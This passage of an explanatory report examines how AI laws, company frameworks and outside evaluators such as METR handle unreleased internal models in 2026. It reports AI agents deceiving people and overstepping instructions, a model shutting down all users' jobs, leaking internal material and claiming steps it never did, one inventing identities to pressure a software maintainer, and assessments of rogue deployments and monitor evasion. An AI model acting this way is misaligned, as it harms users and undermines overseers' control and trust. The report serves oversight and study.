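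Senate negotiators had their own draft by September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither draft seems to have become law by early December 2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would go further, with evaluators working inside the labs.

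The state laws stand for now, though the executive branch is putting some pressure on them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump's order against state AI regulation, the National Law Review notes. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### Voluntary agreements

The federal government has relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. In August 2026 it presented a testing framework to leading AI companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has not published the framework's text. According to a blog post by Alex Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. If that is right, the framework is another test tied to release, and a company that plans no release has no date from which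 to count back the 30 days.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is more about how the companies run themselves. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that frontier models are subject to four layers of controls and calls the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

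Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

It isn't clear whether the accord covers unreleased models. A safety team and an auditor work for the whole company, so they could examine a model that only its staff use, and the term "frontier models" is broad enough to include one. But an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its release procedures would never need to see an internal model. The January standards could settle this by specifying which models auditors may examine and whether auditors can test those models or only read the company's documents.

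The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, is international but looser. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could cover an incident with an internal model. A company could keep the promise of testing without showing an unreleased model to anyone, because the promise leaves so much to the signatories.

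### Distraction, habit or lobbying

Kwon and Casper blame the gaps on three assumptions that legislators took from product-safety law: that development ends before deployment begins, that the danger comes from use by outsiders, and that a company's duties start when it puts the product on the market. If Kwon and Casper are right, legislators would have tied duties to release even without scandals over chatbots, because they usually regulate products that way.

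The federal bill supports this explanation. Its evaluations would test for scheming and loss of control, so its drafters were clearly thinking about very capable AI. They still wrote a ban that applies only when a model leaves the company.

SB 53 is harder to explain as the result of either habit or distraction. In its findings, the legislature describes a need to track "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and suggests that weaker models may need a law later. An earlier version of the bill covered models below the computing threshold, but legislators removed them. If attention to weaker models had crowded out concern about stronger ones, legislators would have been unlikely to leave the weaker ones out deliberately and mention internal use several times.

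The bill's history suggests that opposition to the bill was another cause. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on the bill, lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". One replaced public disclosure of risk assessments of internal models with confidential summaries. So legislators had noticed the internal models and had planned to make those assessments public.

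The same changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The opposition therefore weakened the whole bill and was not aimed only at internal models. The analysis lists industry groups among the opponents and Anthropic among the supporters, but does not specify who objected to which provision. Some opponents may have had a good reason to object to publishing assessments of unreleased models, since these could reveal trade secrets or help someone steal a model.

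Governments regulate some dangerous activities before anything goes on sale, so habit is not a complete explanation either. Kwon and Casper mention that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and that drug companies must submit trial plans before testing a drug on people. In both cases the danger begins before a sale, as METR argues it does with AI. Product law probably explains why release is the default trigger, while lobbying and concern for confidentiality help explain why California's departure from it was so limited. The texts contain little sign that attention to weaker models caused the gaps, though we can't learn from them about any frontier bills that failed because legislators ran out of time.

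Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes an incentive to move testers from internal models to releases. The laws could strengthen that incentive, whatever caused the gaps. Under SB 53, customers, journalists and competitors can read the assessment of a released model, while a few state officials read a summary about internal use.

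## Company records: when models are tested and how much effort goes in

The laws leave much of the timing of internal tests to the companies, and few say when they run them. The best comparison of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers on safety and sends each a survey.

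### Whether outside tests come before internal use

One question the Future of Life Institute asks companies is whether outside organisations finished their safety tests before or after "broad internal deployment", which it defines as many teams having the model for normal use. A company can also answer that only the tests for scheming, hacking and situational awareness (how well a model understands its own circumstances, such as being tested) came first. The institute asked the same question in late 2025 for its *AI Safety Index* (2025).

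| | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Returned the survey | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |
| Did not return it | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |
| Outside tests finished after broad internal use | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Outside tests finished before it | One company | One company |
| Only some tests finished before it | One company | None |

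In 2026, only two of nine companies stated the order, and they gave opposite answers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had commissioned no outside tests, and the other two respondents didn't answer. The instructions in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) allow companies to skip any question that is difficult or inconvenient. Participation has improved since July 2025, when three of seven companies took part, according to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025).

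OpenAI's answer is less damning than it looks because the question is about when outside tests ended, not when they started. OpenAI says it gave testers early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as near-final ones, so some tests may have started before most staff had the model. OpenAI could also have run its own tests before then. The more serious limitation is that the questions about outside tests are only about each company's most capable released model, so the answers don't cover outside testing of unreleased models.

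The Future of Life Institute also asks companies how much safety testing they require before broad internal use of a model. In late 2025, one company said it had no formal requirements, and another said it required the same effort as for a release. OpenAI referred to its framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" capability level, and said it had no such model.

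By 2026 OpenAI had changed its answer. It said that internal use becomes a risk in itself at the lower "High" level of hacking ability, because a model that capable might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It also described a system that monitors its internal coding agents. Z.ai said it had formal rules for internal use, though less strict ones than for release. Anthropic, asked which safeguards it requires, wrote only that its approach was "nuanced" and "rigorous" and depended on the product and type of harm, so its approach can't be compared with other companies'.

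### What the frameworks require

Companies' published frameworks are more specific. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve of them, all twelve include safeguards for deployment, while eight include conditions for halting development. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have revised theirs since. The main rules in the versions that the Future of Life Institute reviewed in 2026 are:

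| Framework | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | Log all critical AI development work and have AI check the logs; tied to the threshold for automated research | Publish how a significantly more capable model changes the company's risk assessment |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models rated "High" in cybersecurity; safeguards during development for any model rated "Critical" | Sufficient safeguards for any model rated "High" |
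| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Count high-risk internal uses in the risk assessment of models that reach a set level of stealth and situational awareness | Safeguards against misuse for models at a critical capability level |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Assess catastrophic risk regularly and send summaries to authorities "as appropriate" | Publish a report on risks, test results and safeguards |

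All four mention internal use, so attention to releases has not stopped these companies from thinking about it. The law may have helped, since Meta's promise to send summaries to authorities closely resembles the duty in California's SB 53, which took effect three months before Meta published this version.

The internal rules also leave more to the company's judgement. Google DeepMind decides which internal uses are high-risk and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Anthropic lists some stronger controls, including enforcing its usage policy against staff up to the chief executive, but only as recommendations for the whole industry.

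OpenAI's rule for "High" cybersecurity models is the most concrete of the four. The company's framework gives examples of suitable safeguards, which the Future of Life Institute summarises as an AI monitor that watches for harmful actions, human approval of what agents do, reasoning that people can read, and logs that nobody can edit. For other kinds of dangerous capability, the clearest duty that applies regardless of release plans starts only at "Critical".

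A company's own policies may not require it to tell anyone when it discovers an unacceptable danger in an unreleased model. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body in that case. Google DeepMind said it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses a material risk to public safety that it has not mitigated.

Recent changes to companies' frameworks seem to loosen promises about both releasing and developing models. Meta's earlier framework called for stopping development at the critical threshold and for not releasing a model at the high one. The current version replaces these with "Develop with mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Google DeepMind said in the first version of its framework that it would put deployment or development on hold in some circumstances, and in the second that it might. Versions 3.0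 and 3.1 contain no such commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay only under conditions that depend on its competitors. If the two kinds of promise competed, one might expect companies to strengthen one while weakening the other. Competition between companies explains the changes better than competition between models for attention, since it gives a company reason to loosen both kinds of promise at once.

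### Claude Mythos Preview: one day of review, then six weeks of use

Anthropic's records for Mythos Preview show what the company checked before its staff started using the model and what it learned only afterwards. With earlier models, Anthropic allowed internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review, during which only a small group could use the model in agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding product.

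Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They gave the model a week's worth of real requests from internal coding work and monitored what it did. They also checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. They ran a set of simulated scenarios twice, the second time suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused. The reviewers found no sign of coherent harmful goals. After research leaders looked at the results, Anthropic opened the model to wider internal use on 24 February 2026.

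The review found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes made up steps and claimed to have done them. But the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model.

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a particular evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. Anthropic concluded that the model was taking reckless shortcuts on tasks people had given it and had no hidden aim. The company changed the training several times in response. It also admits that it was "not aware of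 the level of risk" when it first started using these versions.

More staff might not have prevented this. Anthropic's automated testing tool had trouble simulating the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred. That behaviour was also rare, so testers would have needed many sessions to see it. Restricting the model to a small group made the review safer but meant it was used for fewer kinds of work. Anthropic also says the short window led reviewers to concentrate on the most blatant failures. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, calls the review an important detail that others have overlooked.

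A longer review would probably have caught more, but some faults may show up only in real work. If so, monitored internal use is a form of scrutiny as well as a source of danger, and a company needs good monitoring from the first day to learn from it safely. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, rehearse it on earlier snapshots, and run more tests inside the tools its staff use.

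In the six weeks before the announcement on 7 April, as the final version took shape, Anthropic assessed it much more thoroughly. The main behavioural audit alone included 2,300 simulated sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios, some of them now with real tools and copies of the company's own code. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for risks such as hacking and loss of control. Anthropic estimated that the alignment assessment took many hundreds of hours of expert time. Even 800 hours would be only 20 working weeks for one person, though the estimate excludes the tests for hacking and biology.

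Anthropic did all this for a model it had decided not to sell to the public. It says it held the alignment assessment to the standard of a full public release, partly to learn lessons for later models. That is evidence against the idea that companies examine a model closely only when they have customers to satisfy. Anthropic also ran its usual tests for political bias and for the wellbeing of chatbot users, which it called less relevant for a model with so few users. These routine public-release tests took up some of the effort spent on a strong, restricted model, but probably not much, because such tests are largely automated.

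The timing of publication did depend on release. Anthropic's risk reports cover its released models, and internal ones if the company judges that they pose significant extra risk. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must also publish how that model changes the report's analysis. Its latest risk report had covered no model stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had to publish an update when it offered Mythos Preview to partners, six weeks after staff had begun using the model. If Anthropic had kept the model entirely internal, the update would have depended on the company's own judgment of the risk.

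### Time, staff and money

Few companies publish figures on how much effort goes into scrutiny, and most of those available concern released models or no particular model. The figures below come from the 2026 index, except for the two about Mythos Preview.

| Kind of effort | Published figure | Which models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Longest access for an outside tester | More than two weeks, at two companies | Released |
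| Computing use by outside testers | Higher limits than customers get, but still capped, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | Released |
| Review before wide internal use | 24 hours, about a dozen assessments | Mythos Preview, then unreleased |
| Alignment assessment | Many hundreds of expert hours | Mythos Preview, early and final versions |
| Technical safety staff | More than 10 at Z.ai | Mainly products |
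| Credits for outside researchers | Usually $1,000 at Anthropic, up to $1,000 at OpenAI | Released |
| Grants for safety research | $5 million to $15 million a year from Google DeepMind; $7.5 million from OpenAI to a fund set up by Britain's AI Security Institute | No particular model |

Two weeks of outside testing is short even for a released model. The companies could have chosen "more than three weeks" or "more than five weeks", so their answer presumably means two to three weeks, or 10 to 15 working days. The European Commission's code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks and methods.

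According to Longterm Wiki, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut outside testing of some models from months to days. OpenAI has since described a wide programme for GPT-5.5, with government institutes in Britain and the United States testing it for hacking and biological risks, and specialist firms examining deception and ways around its safeguards. The two accounts cover different things, so they can't establish whether testing time has recovered. The earlier cut could have helped test the crowding-out claim. If release testing had been keeping people away from stronger internal models, shortening it should have freed some of them to work on those models, but OpenAI has published nothing that would show how they spent that time.

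The institute asks companies how many people work mainly on technical safety research, and in 2026 only Z.ai gave a number. Its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around the model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but didn't give their sizes. Even complete answers would have shown little about how companies divide effort between released and unreleased models, because the institute asks them to separate product safety from longer-term research instead. A team that studies deception, for example, could spend all its time on released models or all of it on unreleased ones.

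A $1,000 credit pays only for queries to released models, so a university group can use it to test a newer release but not an internal model. Anthropic reserves deeper access for what it calls a very limited number of testing partnerships. The larger grants could fund methods that work on any model, including internal ones if the companies adopt those methods.

Companies also pay bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who find faults. The index counts these as external testing and credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Outsiders need access to a system to find its faults, so bounties mostly direct attention to released models unless the company invites people to test one early. But a company that learns of a new way around its safeguards can check its internal models for the same weakness, provided those models have the safeguards at all.

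### No published split between released and unreleased models

No developer seems to publish how it divides its safety effort between released and unreleased models, and the crowding-out claim is mainly about that division. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether testers spend fewer hours on internal models when a release is near, or whether total effort grows when a released model attracts criticism.

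Even a willing company would find such a figure hard to define. Mythos Preview was an internal model in March and a partly released one in April, so the same week of testing served both stages. Anthropic released its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Like the later 5.1 versions, they are two configurations of one model, and they share a system card. A test of the shared model's capabilities applies to both, while a test of Fable 5's filters applies mostly to Fable 5. A record of testing hours by date, with the snapshot and safeguards tested, would be more useful than a single percentage. Companies may already have much of this information in their evaluation logs, at least for automated tests.

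The closest thing to a documented trade-off involves an outside evaluator, METR, and runs opposite to the crowding-out claim. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly. It said this was because METR had limited capacity and a broader pilot took priority. In that pilot, METR regularly assesses risks from automated research and loss of control. Longer-term work on OpenAI's riskiest uses of AI therefore took priority over testing a model about to be released.

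## Outside assessments: what evaluators were shown and what they found

In 2026 METR tested individual AI models shortly before their release, with about two weeks of access. It also assessed whole AI companies, including models that only their staff could use. Comparing the results gives some idea of what pre-release tests miss and whether the two kinds of work compete for the same few evaluators.

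### Release-based testing: ten days with Claude Mythos 5.1

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release to judge how capable the model was at AI research. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access and let it see the model's reasoning. METR ran a small number of its own tests. In one, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. Another is a restricted version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly.

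METR used these tests to supplement its main source, information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI's role in the company's research. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the model's effect on its research was in line with current trends, and that METR's findings were consistent with this. Those findings are weaker confirmation than this suggests, because most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic. METR could check whether the conclusion followed from the 212 scores, but it could rerun few of the benchmarks in ten days.

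METR also had ten days to test Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, and ran five tasks. In its summary for that model (2026), METR states that the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. METR also did not assess the model's alignment. Readers told only that an outside organisation had tested Opus 5.5 before release could easily assume that it had done both.

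A longer test would not necessarily have helped, because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. In June it gave Claude Mythos 5 a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a ceiling on the model's abilities quickly. According to METR's summary for Mythos 5 (2026), the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, and METR could not establish a ceiling. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. Anthropic also shared a little evidence that the model was roughly on trend.

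When an evaluator's own tests become too easy, it has to depend more on what the company provides. This problem has continued since June. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models.

### Entity-based assessment: four companies' internal models

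METR (2025) announced a different approach in its November 2025 progress report. It would regularly assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of AI, and combine the results into a public report on the industry.

The pilot Frontier Risk Report covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used them, the safeguards in place and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

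In the pilot, METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

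In assessing agents' motives, METR found that on hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing one model before release. Whether a rogue deployment would survive depends on how many agents a company runs, what they can access and how quickly people would respond, none of which is a property of the model. For misalignment risks, METR considers company-wide assessment much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its release. METR designed the exercise, so it is not a neutral judge of it, but its reasoning seems right.

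METR based the pilot partly on its own evaluations of public models, on system cards and on other published research. It later used the Frontier Risk Report as background for its release tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. So work carried over in both directions, though METR doesn't say how much effort this saved.

The pilot had serious limits, most of which METR disclosed itself. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the exercise without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it thought they mattered greatly to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies and says this affected the pilot's design and some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it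 could not solidly defend and that had little to do with the core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

No company had the right to approve METR's public report. The companies got a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval.

These limits weaken conclusions about any single company more than conclusions about the industry. METR could establish that small rogue deployments were plausible without naming the company where they were most likely. But a customer or regulator can't tell from the report which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards.

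### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR also reviews the arguments Anthropic makes about its own models. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, having seen an unredacted copy of the report. Two months later, METR's review of another Anthropic report (2026) addressed the claim that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

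METR agreed with the claim but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff that was too small and too coarse to establish much, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on this evidence alone. It agreed because of what had happened since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

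The lack of public reports is evidence only because the model was public. If a great many people have used a model for months and none has automated a field of research with it, the model probably can't do so. Nobody outside the company can use an internal model, so a lack of reports about it is almost no evidence of what it can do. METR could use the lack of reports to make up for the weakness of an argument about Opus 4.6, but it could not have done this for a model that Anthropic never released.

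On 20 October METR published its review of the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. In that section, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

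METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. This reassurance is short-lived because the argument has to be made again for each stronger model, whereas safeguards that work might also protect against the next one. The report covered models as of July, and by October Anthropic had trained at least two more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the models of 15 July had posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It formed this view during a much deeper investigation, which it published the same day.

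### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

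METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the team held this view.

The public part of the case uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the rates as about 15 points a year before that date and 29 after.

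The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

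METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work, about twelvefold on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour still has to wait for it to run, so models won't necessarily improve twelve times as fast even if the work feels that much faster.

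Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could reveal that it had relied on redacted evidence and roughly what kind. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from this that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

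Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She pointed out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control, so auditors have no standard to apply. A financial auditor can keep a client's books confidential because outsiders know what an audit involves. METR is still working out its methods, and other researchers can't easily criticise an inference when they can't see what it is based on.

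METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public statement and its private estimate. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

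As part of its investigation, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. The result would not have settled whether released models take scrutiny away from unreleased ones, because that depends on how the safety share is divided between them. But it would have been rare outside evidence about how a developer allocates its resources.

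METR's three kinds of access compare as follows:

| | Release test of Mythos 5.1 | Four-company pilot | Autumn assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model | Agents used inside four companies | Pace of one company's research |
| Time | 10 business days of model access | One-month assessment window | 11 weeks |
| Hands-on use of unreleased models | Yes, before release | Yes | No |
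| Information from the company | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview | Capabilities, internal use, safeguards, pace of progress | Scores of unreleased models, training data, about 15 interviews |
| Company's control over the text | Could review and edit it | Could redact its own information or leave silently | Could redact any non-public information |

The third column is surprising, since METR calls this its "high-access" assessment. METR neither requested nor received the use of unreleased models for it, and worked from records and interviews. However, it had already tried one of the models in an ordinary release test. According to METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), the version it tested in September appears in the autumn assessment as "Model 3 Early". METR found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and refers readers to the autumn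 assessment for a fuller picture. METR's hands-on experience with the model therefore came from the release test, while the wider context came from the company-wide autumn assessment.

Hands-on access may become easier. Brinsa cites a Reuters story of 15 October headlined as Anthropic granting METR employee-level access to its models.

### Why released models can hide the acceleration

A jump in capability can come from a one-off improvement or from a lasting increase in speed, and for some months the two look almost the same. Suppose that in October 2025 a new technique had added 10 points at once, after which progress continued at the old rate of 15 points a year. After eight months the total gain would be 20 points. A lasting increase to 29 points a year would have produced about 19. Only later do the two come apart: after a full year the one-off jump gives 25 points and the lasting increase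 gives 29. (The 10-point jump is invented for illustration.)

So the most informative models are the newest ones, which outsiders don't have. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a one-off jump at Mythos, with the rate of improvement otherwise unchanged. Anthropic had raised a similar possibility in its August risk report. METR tested it by fitting two accounts, a one-off jump and a lasting increase in the rate, to Mythos 5 and earlier models, then comparing their predictions with the scores of four later models (Opus 5.5 and the internal Models 2, 3 and 4). 新智元 reports that the lasting increase fitted better in 81% of statistical samples, with an error of 1.9 points against 3.9 for the one-off jump.

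That is decent evidence, but it comes from only four models from one company over a few months, so the other account remains fairly plausible. Including the internal models also changed the estimate less than one might expect. Mowshowitz reports that it rose from about 1.7, in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9 when the recent internal models were included. Both numbers are well inside METR's interval. People could already see from published figures that something had sped up, but not whether it was continuing.

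Experts still underestimated the speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had expected it to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

### How far internal models are ahead

Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in September or October, scored 178.6 on the AECI. The best released models in METR's data were Opus 5.5 at 174.5 and Mythos 5.1 at 172.5. The Mythos 5.1 system card gives a score of 161.98 for Mythos 5.1, presumably because Anthropic or METR re-estimated the scale in between, so only differences within one set of scores are meaningful.

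Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 was therefore 4.1 points, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. That was the lead just after a release had narrowed it.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, used METR's chart to estimate the average gap over a longer period. Brinton compared Anthropic's best internal model with its best publicly available one for each day from late February to late September 2026, counting an internal model from the date most employees could use it. The average came to about 5 points. The estimate rises to 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable, and falls to 4.5 under another set of assumptions.

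A five-point gap equals about two months of progress at the recent rate and four months at the old one. As a company improves its models faster, the same lead in points represents less time, so a constant lead in months would mean a growing lead in points.

The choice of dates affects the result. The period starts when staff got the early version of Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model that Anthropic then withheld from the public, and ends just after Model 4 arrived. Starting the period a few months earlier might have produced a smaller gap. Counting from the date when most employees could use a model may also start too late, because a small team can do important work with it before then. Counting from the first internal use would make the gap larger.

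Brinton's figure also compares Anthropic's models only with each other. The public can use other companies' models, which sometimes catch up with those Anthropic is holding back. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions critics who say that OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 equals the restricted Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. If they are right, the public already had access to comparable hacking ability, even though Anthropic restricted its own model.

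A benchmark score doesn't reflect how much computing power people use to run a model. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that companies use "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users do. The figure is rough, but a company running thousands of copies of a model at once can do things that a customer with the same model can't.

A lead of two months is short compared with the delays in published research. In the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, the typical paper tested a model about ten months behind the best public one, or about three months behind among papers that gave the test date. The audit and Brinton's estimate use different scales, so they can be compared only in months. Older models and the wait for publication may do more than secrecy to make academic evidence out of date. Secrecy matters much more for METR, which tests models within weeks.

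### Government evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models. In its January 2025 essay, METR counted AISI among the evaluators whose past work had focused on testing tied to model releases.

The British institute's best-known results from 2026 concern some of the strongest models at the time. The institute tests hacking ability partly with simulated computer networks, in which a model has to chain together dozens of steps that would take human experts hours, days or weeks. *How good is Mythos?* describes its tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on one such network, The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in at least one of ten attempts.

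The institute also tested Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, the model invented identities during the test to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. OpenAI says both governments' institutes tested GPT-5.5 for hacking and biological risks.

In these cases, government testers were not spending their time on weak models, but all three models reached customers in some form. That may be partly because tests of released models are more likely to be made public. A company releasing a model can mention an outside test in its system card, and often has a reason to. If an institute tested a model that the company never released, neither would have an obvious occasion to publish the result. A count of published evaluations would therefore overstate the share of government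 work devoted to released models, and would not show how the institutes divide their staff.

### Whether evaluators' time shows a trade-off

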